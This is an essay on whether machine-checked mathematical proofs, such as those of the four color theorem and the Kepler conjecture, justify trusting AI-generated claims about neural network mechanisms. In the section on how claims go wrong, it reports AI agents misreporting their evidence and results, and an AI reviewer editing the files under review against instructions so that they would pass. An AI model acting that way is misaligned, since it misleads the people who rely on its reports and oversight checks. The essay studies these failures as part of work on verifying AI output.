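# Computer-assisted mathematical proofs as a precedent for trusting machine-generated claims about neural network mechanisms

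## What a mechanism claim is, and the argument from computer-assisted proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a network's training, but the network learns its abilities from data, so even its developers rarely know what procedure it follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of recovering that procedure into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The result is a mechanism claim, a statement about how a network computes something internally. For example, "this part of the network carries the one" is a mechanism claim, while "this network adds correctly" only describes outputs.

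For most of the field's history, people did all of this by hand. Language models now do much of it cheaply. One example is reading an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal parts of a language model that influenced one predicted word, with links showing how strongly each part influenced the next. A researcher has to sort dozens or hundreds of parts into meaningful groups, which can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a small language model do the sorting, which cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 parts and about 60 cents for one of nearly 600. They ran it on 1,000 graphs, used a second model to pick out 10, and reviewed those 10 themselves.

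But checking still takes hours of human work. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by AI agents (language models that plan experiments, run code and act on the results) and 10 by people. The experts reran the code and tried the findings on new cases, taking 2.2 hours per piece on average. This figure is rough, because the experts had co-written the paper and only one of them judged each piece, but at that pace a thousand pieces would take one person more than a year of working time. For a related task, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in March 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools revealed about a prompt of only tens of words.

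### One attention head and two numbers

Suppose a small network's only task is to read two whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the larger. This example simplifies the setup in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks on a version of the task with four numbers.

Such a network is a long calculation. It turns each input number into a list of values, multiplies and adds those values in several stages, and ends with a score for each of the 64 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. The multipliers, called weights, stay fixed once training has ended. An activation is the value that a component of the network takes while the network processes a given input, so activations can change from one input to the next. For example, many activations differ between the input pair 12 and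 47 and the pair 12 and 30.

The important component in this network is an attention head, which moves information from one place in the input to another. The head gives each input number a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and passes on a blend of the numbers in those proportions. If the two scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first number receives the share $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$. In the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, the score went up by about 1.24 on average whenever the number went up by one, so a number received about 3.4 times the attention of a number one smaller. With that slope and only two input numbers, the head would put about 77 per cent of its attention on 47 if the other number were 46, and more than 99 per cent if it were 42. The head then copies what it attends to into the answer scores. The mechanism claim is therefore that the attention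 head finds the larger number and copies it to the output.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Here the circuit consists of the head and the stages that encode the numbers and read out the answer. The last number can also influence the answer through a direct path that bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues found that this path contributed almost nothing, so it is not part of the circuit. A large language model has many more components, and a circuit in one may contain dozens of attention heads.

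Attention shares show what the head does, but not that the network depends on it. To test that, researchers use an intervention, replacing an activation during a run to see what changes. For example, they might run the network on 12 and 47 but swap in the activation that the head had on 12 and 30. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 30. If it still answers 47, some other component is producing the answer. Taking the replacement from another input is called resampling. Removing a component's contribution altogether, for instance by setting it to zero, is called ablation. Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position in the list. Average accuracy was 0.9992 before and 0.9993 after, as one would expect if the head responds to a number's size and not to its position.

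*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two things that interventions can show about a circuit. The circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a different input. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

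### How claims go wrong

Mechanism claims about larger networks, including those made by humans, fail too often to be taken on trust. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had labelled it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. On 150 samples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still fit the inputs on which the earlier researchers studied the head. A claim needs a domain, meaning the set or distribution of inputs it covers, and a short label doesn't specify one.

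Claims by AI agents are easiest to grade where the right answer is known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested four language models on 84 small networks, with 163 components in total, that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The most accurate model put 79 per cent of components into the right one of five categories. A different model was best at stating what the whole network was for, with 83 per cent correct. Written descriptions of the components were less accurate, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means fully correct. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well score higher. The pattern of errors is perhaps more informative than the scores. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations but went wrong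 when testing them, because of incomplete test plans and code that failed to run.

Bai and colleagues found a more troubling kind of failure. One agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about a circuit, although the circuit had retained none of the network's performance (−4.2 per cent). A talk on the same work, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes agents that reported ablation experiments which their own code contradicted.

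One remedy is to have another AI system do the checking. Bai and colleagues built a system that reads the report, reruns the code and fills in the same checklist as the human experts. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and raised 51 that they had not, usually in under half an hour for agent-made research. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated this, but anyone who relies on the reviewer still has to ask how far to trust a large language model to judge the original claim.

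### Formal statements, proof assistants and kernels

Mathematicians can use a different kind of judge, which works only on formal statements, meaning claims written in a language exact enough for a program to work on. "The head attends to the larger number" is not exact enough. A formal version might read: for all whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 63 with *a* greater than *b*, in either order, the share of attention that the head gives to *a* exceeds one half. "Share of attention" would stand for the formula above, with the network's weights filled in.

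A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or other programs write a formal statement and build a proof of it, while the software checks every step. Most of its code is there for convenience, to search for proofs, fill in routine steps and store earlier theorems. Only one small part, the kernel, checks whether each proof step is allowed. A correct kernel rejects a flawed proof even if the search code is enormous and full of errors, or an AI system wrote the proof.

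A mathematician writes a proof on paper, by contrast, to persuade a trained reader. For example, they would justify the fact that the larger of *a* and *b* is at least *a* with "clearly" or nothing at all. A formal proof has to split into two cases. If *a* is at most *b*, then the larger number is *b* by definition, and *b* is at least *a* by the assumption of the case. Otherwise the larger number is *a*, and *a* is at least *a* by a basic rule about order. Few people would want to read a long argument written this way, but nobody has to, since the kernel checks it line by line. It also has none of the gaps that a referee of a paper proof must judge whether the author could fill.

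### The argument from precedent

Mathematicians now accept the four color theorem, about colouring maps, and the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, although no person can read either proof in full. A proof assistant has since checked a complete formal proof of each. According to the argument from precedent, people could come to trust machine-written mechanism claims in the same way. An AI system would deliver each claim with something that a small program can check, and people would rely on the check rather than the system. The argument depends on five premises.

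1. People can trust a result although nobody has followed the search that produced it, if an independent check accepts it. An agent might try forty hypotheses about an attention head before it settles on one, and its reasoning might run to thousands of pages. On this premise none of that history matters to whether the surviving claim is true. Someone who rejects the premise may hold that a proof should also give its readers understanding, and that a bare verdict of "accepted" leaves out much of what they wanted.

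2. The check can be small enough for people to trust it. Without this, a check merely relocates the doubt, as happens when one language model reviews another. "Small" means, roughly, that a few competent people can read the whole program and that others can write their own version and compare the verdicts. How much else has to work properly for the verdict to be right, down to the computer on which the program runs, is part of the same question.

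3. Someone can state a mechanism claim exactly enough for a program to check it. For the two-number network this took one sentence, and even there the word "finds" had to become a threshold of one half. Other claims are harder to pin down. Patel and colleagues gave a language model a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Parts of the network associated with rivers were active although the sentence mentioned no water, and when the model went on writing it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They took this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. To check that, a program would need a definition of planning in terms of activations, and a domain of sentences on which the claim should hold. Causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by resampling activations, is one attempt to give such claims an exact form.

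4. There is an affordable check whose acceptance establishes the claim or bounds the chance of error. The two-number network has 4,096 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With four numbers there are nearly 17 million, and Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest list on which they could feasibly run every case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words faces around $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten words, so nobody will ever try them all. A check could then reason from the weights about all inputs at once, which would establish the claim outright. Or it could sample inputs at random and calculate how likely a false claim would be to survive the sample.

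5. The statement that the program checks is the claim that its author meant. Imagine that a kernel accepts a proof that the head always gives more than half of its attention to the larger number. A reader will probably take this to mean that the network uses the head to find its answer. But the formal statement never mentions the answer. It would be equally true of a network that ignored its attention head and got every answer from some other component. The claim that the person or AI system had in mind before anyone made it formal is the intended claim, and a kernel has no access to it.

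## The four color theorem: a proof nobody could read in full

The idea that people can trust a result without following the search behind it was first famously tested in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four color theorem in which a computer had done much of the work. According to the theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries always differ. Each country has to be in one piece, and two countries that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbors.

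Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879. Anyone could read this ordinary paper proof, but eleven years passed before P. J. Heawood showed that one step was wrong.

### How the 1976 proof works

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that every map with fewer countries can be four-coloured. The plan is to list configurations, which are small groups of adjoining countries, so that the list is unavoidable and each configuration on it is reducible. Unavoidable means that every map contains at least one configuration from the list, and reducible means that the configuration cannot occur in the smallest five-colour map. If such a list exists, the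 smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it, so there is no such map.

The simplest interesting case of reducibility is a group of four countries with five borders each, surrounded by a ring of six others, which G. D. Birkhoff dealt with in 1913. If the group occurred in the smallest map that needed five colours, the rest of that map would have a four-colouring, which could give the ring any of 31 colour patterns (not counting those that differ only in which colour is which). For 16 of these patterns, the four countries inside can be coloured straight away. For the other 15, one first swaps two colours, say red and green, throughout a connected patch of red and green countries. The map stays properly coloured, and after a few such swaps the ring has one of the 16 patterns. The whole map would then have a four-colouring after all. Kempe's mistake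 was to make two swaps at once, because one swap can break up the patch that the other needs.

The effect of a swap depends on how the patches connect outside the ring, so one pattern can split into many cases. The number of patterns also grows fast with the size of the ring, from 31 for six countries to 199,291 for fourteen.

To show that a list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used discharging, a method invented by Heinrich Heesch. Each country with $k$ sides gets a charge of $6-k$, so a five-sided country has $+1$, a six-sided one has 0 and a seven-sided one has $-1$. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, which is the only case that matters, Euler's formula implies that the map's charges add up to 12. Countries with four or fewer sides are reducible, so the argument can leave them out.

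Suppose that no five-sided country touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Each five-sided country then has only neighbours with seven or more sides. Let it give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which leaves it with zero. A seven-sided country starts at $-1$, so it would need at least six five-sided neighbours to end above zero. But if six of its seven neighbours were five-sided, two of them would touch. Larger countries stay below zero for the same reason. No country has a positive charge, but the total is still 12. This contradiction proves that every map contains either two adjacent five-sided countries or a five-sided country next to a six-sided one.

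If both of those pairs had been reducible, the theorem would have followed from this short argument. Nobody could show that they were, so the lists grew, and so did the number of rules for moving charge. Appel and Haken ended up with 487 rules, and went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand to confirm that their list was unavoidable. A computer took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Appel and Haken estimated that one person working full time would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations. Their list had 1,936 entries in the July 1976 preprint and 1,482 in the published version, because they had removed repeats.

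### The part that people did by hand

Appel and Haken had five weeks for the final checking before Appel left for a sabbatical in France, and they enlisted their children to help. Laurel Appel checked 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the repairs took five days. Haken found this reassuring. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others, so one bad entry would not invalidate the proof. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, who talked to Haken at the time, recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that Haken, a former engineer, had built in spare strength as one would in a bridge.

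Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, later found a more serious mistake in the discharging argument. He spent the year of his master's thesis checking the argument and got through about 40 per cent of it. Haken took two weeks to correct the error. By the early 1980s there were rumours of a fatal flaw, which Appel and Haken answered in a 1986 article. Their 1989 book corrected every error known by then and supplied further details. Wilson knows of no other significant error in the proof, and the computer's share, which had worried people most, proved reliable. Still, Thomas (1998) wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that he knew of nobody who had independently verified even the hand-made part from beginning to end.

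### Two complaints

When Haken lectured on the proof in Toronto in the summer of 1976, he got polite applause. According to a report that Wilson quotes, mathematician after mathematician was uneasy about the computer, and some suggested, or perhaps hoped, that there was an error in the printouts. Their worry had a recent precedent. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had found an argument that made the theorem depend on a single configuration. Heesch recognised it as one from his list of reducible configurations, and word of a proof began to spread. Shimamoto asked for a fresh test, which the configuration failed after the computer had run for 26 hours.

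Running the same program again is a weak safeguard because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008), it cannot expose a mistake by the programmer, the most common kind of computer error. In defense of computers, the mathematician Ted Swart, who had been working on the problem himself, observed that people, unlike computers, get tired, and their attention wanders. Schmidt's discovery seems to support this.

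The other complaint was that the proof doesn't explain anything. The mathematician Ian Stewart called the result "a kind of monstrous coincidence". He wanted to know why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist, and the only answer was the list itself. Paul Cohen made a similar objection at a Royal Society meeting in 2004. By Lipton's account, Cohen held that the purpose of a proof is to give insight into a problem, not to check that something is true. A guarantee that the program was correct would not have answered either objection. Lipton was willing to call both kinds of argument proofs, and suggested the names "explanatory" and "black-box".

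### Is a proof that nobody can survey still mathematics?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko extended the worry about the program to mathematics as a whole in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that proofs convince mathematicians because they are surveyable, meaning that a person can check them from start to finish. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility part of the Appel–Haken proof. People believe it because a machine ran a program that gave a positive result for every configuration, and because they think the machine and the program are reliable. The run was a physical event, and people judge the reliability of machines from experience. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem accepts that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on experiment.

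Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon's results are so dependable that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko asked how "the computer says" is any different. An AI system that makes a claim about a neural network's mechanism without supplying anything to check would be in much the same position as Simon.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. Surveying an argument is one way to find out whether it is a correct proof, and mathematicians can use other means when it is too long to survey. On this view, the computer extended the range of checking, much as pencil and paper had done, without changing the concept of proof. Swart argued similarly in *The Philosophical Implications of the Four-Color Problem* (1980) that long hand proofs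 depend on memory, notes and trust in colleagues, so a sharp line between them and computer proofs is hard to defend. He did allow for a middle category, "agnograms", for statements that people have checked as best they can without reaching the assurance they expect of a theorem.

Tyler Burge approached the question through the theory of knowledge in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Someone who learns a theorem from a colleague has to hear or read the words, but on Burge's account the senses only give access to the message and are not the reason for believing it. The same can be true of a computer's output, so a belief in the four color theorem could be as independent of experience as any other mathematical belief.

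Teller seems to be right about what a proof is. But his reply leaves open how good the substitute check has to be, and premise 1 depends on the answer.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, and that checking alone is not enough. They were criticising program verification, the attempt to prove that software does what it should. They thought such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to want to read or retell, so this process would never begin. A machine-checked proof about a neural network would face the same objection.

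Thirty years later Lipton still held that the best evidence for a proof is that people use it, generalise it and find other proofs. Lipton, who knew Appel's son, also admitted that he tended to believe Appel and Haken without first-hand knowledge of the proof.

### A shorter proof

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the Appel–Haken proof but gave up after about a week. They decided it would be more instructive to find their own proof along the same lines, which took a year. Their proof uses a list of 633 configurations and only 32 rules for moving charge. They also showed that some configuration from the list always lies within two steps of a country that ends up with positive charge. Heesch had conjectured this, and proving it removed one of the main complications in the older proof.

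The larger change was that a computer also checked the unavoidability argument. Robertson and his colleagues trusted a program more than a person to get through thousands of cases, so they wrote this part in about 13,000 lines of a formal language. A person can read and check any one of these lines, but Thomas conceded that checking them all would take more persistence than he and his co-authors had.

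One of Thomas's students verified the reducibility part, a second wrote a new version of the unavoidability part in another programming language, and a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar confirmed both parts with his own programs. This is better evidence than rerunning the original programs, because separate programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. The whole computation took a few hours on an ordinary computer. Thomas acknowledged that readers still had to trust, among other things, the compiler (which turns a program into machine instructions) and the hardware. He thought these were far less likely to give the same wrong answer on every machine than a person was to make an error checking the same number of cases.

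### Gonthier's formal proof

Another option was to prove that the program itself was correct. In a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that a more convincing proof of the theorem would require more use of the computer. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program gives a positive answer. A proof-checking program could then check that proof.

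Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research did essentially this between 2000 and 2005, using the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). He began by proving that part of the code written by Robertson and his colleagues was correct. This showed only that the code matched a specification, so he then had to ask whether the specification was right. He decided that the only way to settle this was to formalise the proof of the whole theorem.

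Gonthier's main technique is computational reflection, or proof by reflection. Coq contains a small programming language, and it treats two statements as the same if one turns into the other by calculation. A proof that $4 = 4$ is therefore also a proof that $2 + 2 = 4$, because Coq does the addition when it compares the two. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes how Gonthier used this technique on the reducibility cases.

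1. He wrote a program in Coq's language that takes the description of a configuration and returns true or false.
2. He defined separately, in mathematical terms, what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
3. He proved a theorem connecting the two: for every configuration, if the program returns true, the configuration is reducible.
4. For each of the 633 configurations, he applied this theorem. All that remains to prove is that the program returns true for that configuration. Coq runs the program, and the remaining statement becomes "true = true", which needs no argument.

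One of the configurations has a ring of fourteen countries, and a longhand proof would go through more than 20 million cases. The formal proof for this configuration takes two logical steps, although Coq needed an hour to check them. Checking the entire theorem took Coq three days, whereas the programs of Robertson and his colleagues had taken about three hours a decade earlier. Nobody has to judge the program by reading or testing it, because Coq checks the proof that the program is correct and also runs the program. The checking software must therefore be able to run programs as well as follow logical steps. Gonthier considered this a small addition, because any practical system for formal proofs has to replace parameters with values anyway, and running programs of this restricted kind involves little more.

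The calculations turned out to be the easier part. The reducibility proof took a few months of part-time work, while the theory of maps took a few years. In earlier proofs, readers could see from a drawing that, for example, a closed loop has an inside and an outside. Coq can't use drawings, so Gonthier replaced them with hypermaps, structures that hold the same information in a form a program can calculate with.

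A hypermap consists of a finite set of points, called darts, and three functions that take each dart to another. On an ordinary map there is one dart in each corner of each region. One function leads around a region, another around a meeting point, and the third across a border. Applying all three in the right order leads back to the starting dart. To find out whether the map is flat, one counts how many separate cycles each function makes. If $E$, $N$ and $F$ are the numbers of cycles for borders, meeting points and regions, $D$ is the number of darts and $C$ the number of connected pieces, the map is flat when

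$$E + N + F = D + 2C.$$

A map of a single triangular island in the sea has three borders, three corners, two regions (the island and the sea) and six darts, three inside the triangle and three outside. The left side is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and the right side is 6 + 2 = 8. A program can do this count for a map of any size, and much of the proof needs only this kind of counting.

Gonthier first proved the theorem for hypermaps, but understanding exactly what that version meant required reading some 5,000 lines of technical definitions. He therefore went on to prove it for ordinary regions of the plane, a step he had originally planned to leave informal. The final statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines on the real numbers, out of some 60,000 lines. Gonthier therefore claims in *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008) that only the statement needs human review and that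 Coq checks the other 99.8 per cent. People still need to read the remaining 0.2 per cent carefully, because if the definition of "adjacent" were subtly wrong, Coq could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

### Which complaint the formal proof answered

Gonthier's proof addresses the worry that the program might be wrong about as well as anyone could ask. Coq's kernel has checked the program, the hand-made arguments and the connections between them. People still have to trust things such as the processor and Coq itself, but thousands of unrelated jobs have tested these.

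That supports premise 1, though less strongly than it first appears. By Gonthier's account, the shorter proof and Appel and Haken's book had already cleared up most doubts before he started. Mathematicians had come to believe the theorem in roughly the way that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe, through new proofs, independent programs and further results by the same method. The case shows that a formal check can settle whether a result is true, but not that people will believe a result because of a formal check alone, which is all the support most machine-written claims about neural networks would have. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is a better test of whether people will, because the referees had been unable to finish checking the original proof.

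The formal proof did much less to address Stewart and Cohen's concern. Gonthier claims that formalising an argument forces people to understand why it works, and the hypermap definition of flatness does make it clearer what a map is. But it doesn't explain why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist, and the proof still needs 633 configurations. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gives another proof that uses only the simplest kind of reducibility, but it needs 2,822. Any proof that takes this approach must include a configuration with a ring of at least twelve countries, so a pencil-and-paper version is very unlikely. Lipton still listed a proof without computer search as an open problem in *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023).

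How much this matters for claims about mechanisms depends on the claim. The four color theorem is a single sentence, and mathematicians looked to its proof for the explanation. A claim about a neural network's mechanism is supposed to be the explanation. If a kernel confirms that an attention head finds the larger of two numbers and copies it to the output, the reader has learned how the network works, even if the proof is a million lines long. Stewart's complaint would apply again if the claim were a list of thousands of components with no visible pattern.

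## The Kepler conjecture: from doubtful referees to a formal proof

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, with each ball resting in a hollow of the layer below. Johannes Kepler stated it in 1611. The balls in this arrangement, called the face-centered cubic packing, fill $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the space, or about 74 per cent. Shifting the layers gives infinitely many other packings of the same density.

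### The 1998 proof

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Since a packing has infinitely many balls, they first had to reduce the problem to a single ball and its close neighbours. For discs in the plane, this can be done by dividing the plane into cells, each containing the points closer to one disc's centre than to any other. The same method fails in three dimensions. Hales (2022) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a ball's neighbours can be arranged so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cell of a ball in Kepler's packing. A few balls can therefore be packed more tightly than the conjecture allows for space as a whole. Much of the work went into designing a division of space that avoids this problem.

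The rest of the proof uses three bodies of code to show that no arrangement around one ball can give a counterexample. A graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, can record which neighbours are close to each other, and in this case it can be drawn without crossings. Hales called a graph tame if it meets the conditions that the graph of a counterexample would have to meet. A Java program listed the tame graphs, just over 5,000 of them. For each one, other programs showed that the constraints on distances and angles in a real arrangement contradict one another. They used linear programming, a standard method for systems of inequalities in which the unknowns are never squared or multiplied together. The remaining code proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, containing square roots and arctangents, which the argument uses throughout.

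### What the referees could not certify

The *Annals of Mathematics* asked Hales to submit the proof, which came to 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data. A panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, began work in 1999. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison et al., 2010), most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. The referees checked many specific assertions in detail, ran some computer experiments, and found every assertion they tested essentially correct. They became convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not certify the whole proof because it contained a great many inequalities with little structure to connect them, and a person could not reliably check every step.

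After four years the panel gave up, and Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, had hoped that a complete check would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs, but Plus Magazine quoted him as saying, "We failed." The journal planned to print a caveat with the paper but, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, left it out. An abridged version appeared in 2005 and the full proof in 2006.

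The programs would have been hard to check. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson another 137,000 lines of C. They had run the programs thousands of times over four years, and some of the calculations cited in the proof were later hard to find in the code. They had also added optimisations, often without comments, to make the programs fast enough for the computers of the 1990s. The referees only glanced at the Java program that listed the graphs.

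The refereeing of the Kepler proof is probably the closest human parallel to a person judging a long argument written by an AI system. The referees assessed the strategy and tested samples, as such a person would. A figure like 99 per cent expresses how confident this left them, but nobody could derive it from the samples, because an error might have been in a part they had not tested. The review also had twelve specialists and four years for a single result, and most reviewers of claims about neural network mechanisms will have less expertise and time.

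### Rewriting the proof

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof, partly, he admits, out of frustration and to bypass the referees. He called the project Flyspeck, a word chosen for the letters F, P and K, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project* (2006) describes the proof as a natural choice for formalisation because it relies on relatively few outside results. The work grew into a collaboration between groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and ended on 10 August 2014. Most of it used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long.

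Hales distinguishes between scribes, who formalise a proof faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it first. He counts himself as a revisionist. Each week he considered whether it would help more to improve the mathematics or to formalise what he had, and until shortly before the end he chose to improve the mathematics. At one point the revised text was nearly 600 pages long, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. Hales also replaced ordinary graphs with the hypermaps that Gonthier had used for maps.

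The resulting book, *Dense Sphere Packings* (2012), was the blueprint for the formal proof. Its central theorem is that a weighted count of a ball's neighbours never exceeds 12. For balls of radius 1, a neighbour that touches the ball has its centre at distance 2 and counts as 1. The weight falls steadily with distance and reaches 0 at 2.52. In Kepler's packing the total is exactly 12, because each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to count. The three calculations rule out any arrangement with a higher total.

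Formalisation exposed hundreds of small errors and one serious gap. At one point in the original proof, Hales had simplified an arrangement by sliding a group of points rigidly until it met another group, without considering that a nearby point might block the movement. Hales, Harrison and colleagues needed about thirteen pages to show that this never happens. They found the gap while preparing the blueprint, before any proof assistant had checked that part. Much of the benefit therefore came from having to write everything out, and someone who receives a finished proof from a machine may not get it.

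Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that nobody can say the 1998 proof or its code is free of errors, because they formalised a different proof. The formal proof establishes the theorem, but it does not fully answer the referees' question about the original argument.

### The three calculations

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalised the classification of graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle. They rewrote the Java program as definitions in Isabelle's logic. The program starts with a polygon and repeatedly divides it into smaller faces, abandoning a partly drawn graph once it clearly cannot lead to a tame graph. They proved that the program never discards a tame graph. It may keep some graphs that are not tame, but a later stage of the proof eliminates those too. Isabelle then ran the program and confirmed that every graph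 it produced was on the stored list.

The original list of 5,128 entries turned out to be complete, though removing duplicates and graphs that were not tame cut it to 2,771. Marchal's division of space later changed the definition of tameness, and a search through about two billion graphs produced the final list of 18,762. The work also uncovered a mistake in a symmetry shortcut in the Java program, which the referees had skimmed. The 1998 calculation happened never to run the faulty code, but an early draft of the blueprint did, and missed two graphs.

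For the linear programs, the proof assistant has to show that a set of constraints contradicts itself. For example, suppose that $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. Replacing $x^2$ with a separate unknown $y$, and keeping only the fact that $y \ge 4$, makes the constraints linear. They then imply that $x + y$ is both at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible. Steven Obua ruled out 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs this way in his 2008 thesis. For the rest, the simplified constraints were too loose to conflict, so the proof had to split those graphs into cases. Alexey Solovyev completed this part for the new list, which required 43,078 linear programs. An outside solver found the multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction, so HOL Light only had to do the final arithmetic, which took about 15 hours in total.

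The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest part. A computer cannot try every value of a continuous variable, so the proof uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, to show that $x - \arctan x$ is positive for every $x$ from 1 to 2, one can start from the fact that $\arctan x$ lies between 0.78 and 1.11 over that range. The difference then lies between $1 - 1.11 = -0.11$ and $2 - 0.78 = 1.22$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the difference is positive, because the lower one pairs the smallest $x$ with the largest arctangent, which occur at different points. Splitting the range in two solves the problem. From 1 to 1.5 the difference is at least $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and from 1.5 to 2 it is at least $1.5 - 1.11 = 0.39$.

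Splitting takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Many of Hales's inequalities have six, one for each edge of a tetrahedron, and halving all six ranges produces 64 boxes, each of which may need halving again. Solovyev reduced the number of splits by bounding the function on each box using its value at the middle and a limit on how fast it can change. In the example, this gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927 without any splitting. A search program determined in advance where to split and how many digits to keep, and HOL Light then used those choices to prove the result.

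HOL Light did all of this arithmetic as logical steps, without the processor's own floating-point instructions. That removed a source of error in the original code, which had changed the processor's rounding settings in at least 400 places. Hales had reworked the inequalities until ordinary programs could check them in about 10 hours, but the formal check took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud in July and August 2014. A second run at Radboud University that October took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

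### Joining the parts

In one session, HOL Light proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities and the graph classification are correct. That proof covers the blueprint's text and the linear programs. The two conditions had to be proved outside that session, so no single run of any program has proved the whole conjecture.

The team proved the inequalities in many parallel HOL Light sessions. HOL Light does not normally let a theorem pass from one session to another, so the team wrote a modified version for this purpose. It accepts a theorem without repeating its proof if a digital fingerprint shows that the statement, and every definition and axiom behind it, is the same in both sessions. An auditor therefore has to examine the modified version as well as the kernel.

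Transferring the graph classification from Isabelle to HOL Light was harder. Isabelle had proved it by translating definitions into an ordinary programming language, running the program and accepting the result as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel doesn't allow this, so it could not replay the proof. Instead, the team translated the statement and all the definitions it depends on into HOL Light by hand, and used the statement there as an assumption.

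Anyone who accepts the final theorem must therefore trust that the translated statement means the same as the original. If someone copied a definition wrongly, the HOL Light proof would depend on a statement that was never proved in Isabelle. The two systems must also use the same list of graphs, which is easier to ensure because both generated it from one file. Lastly, a theorem proved in Isabelle's logic must also be true in HOL Light's. Hales and colleagues argue that this holds because the classification concerns only finitely many possibilities. It could in principle be written out as a single formula of "and", "or" and "not", which means the same in both systems. They considered the hand translation their greatest vulnerability to error, although it required only rote copying.

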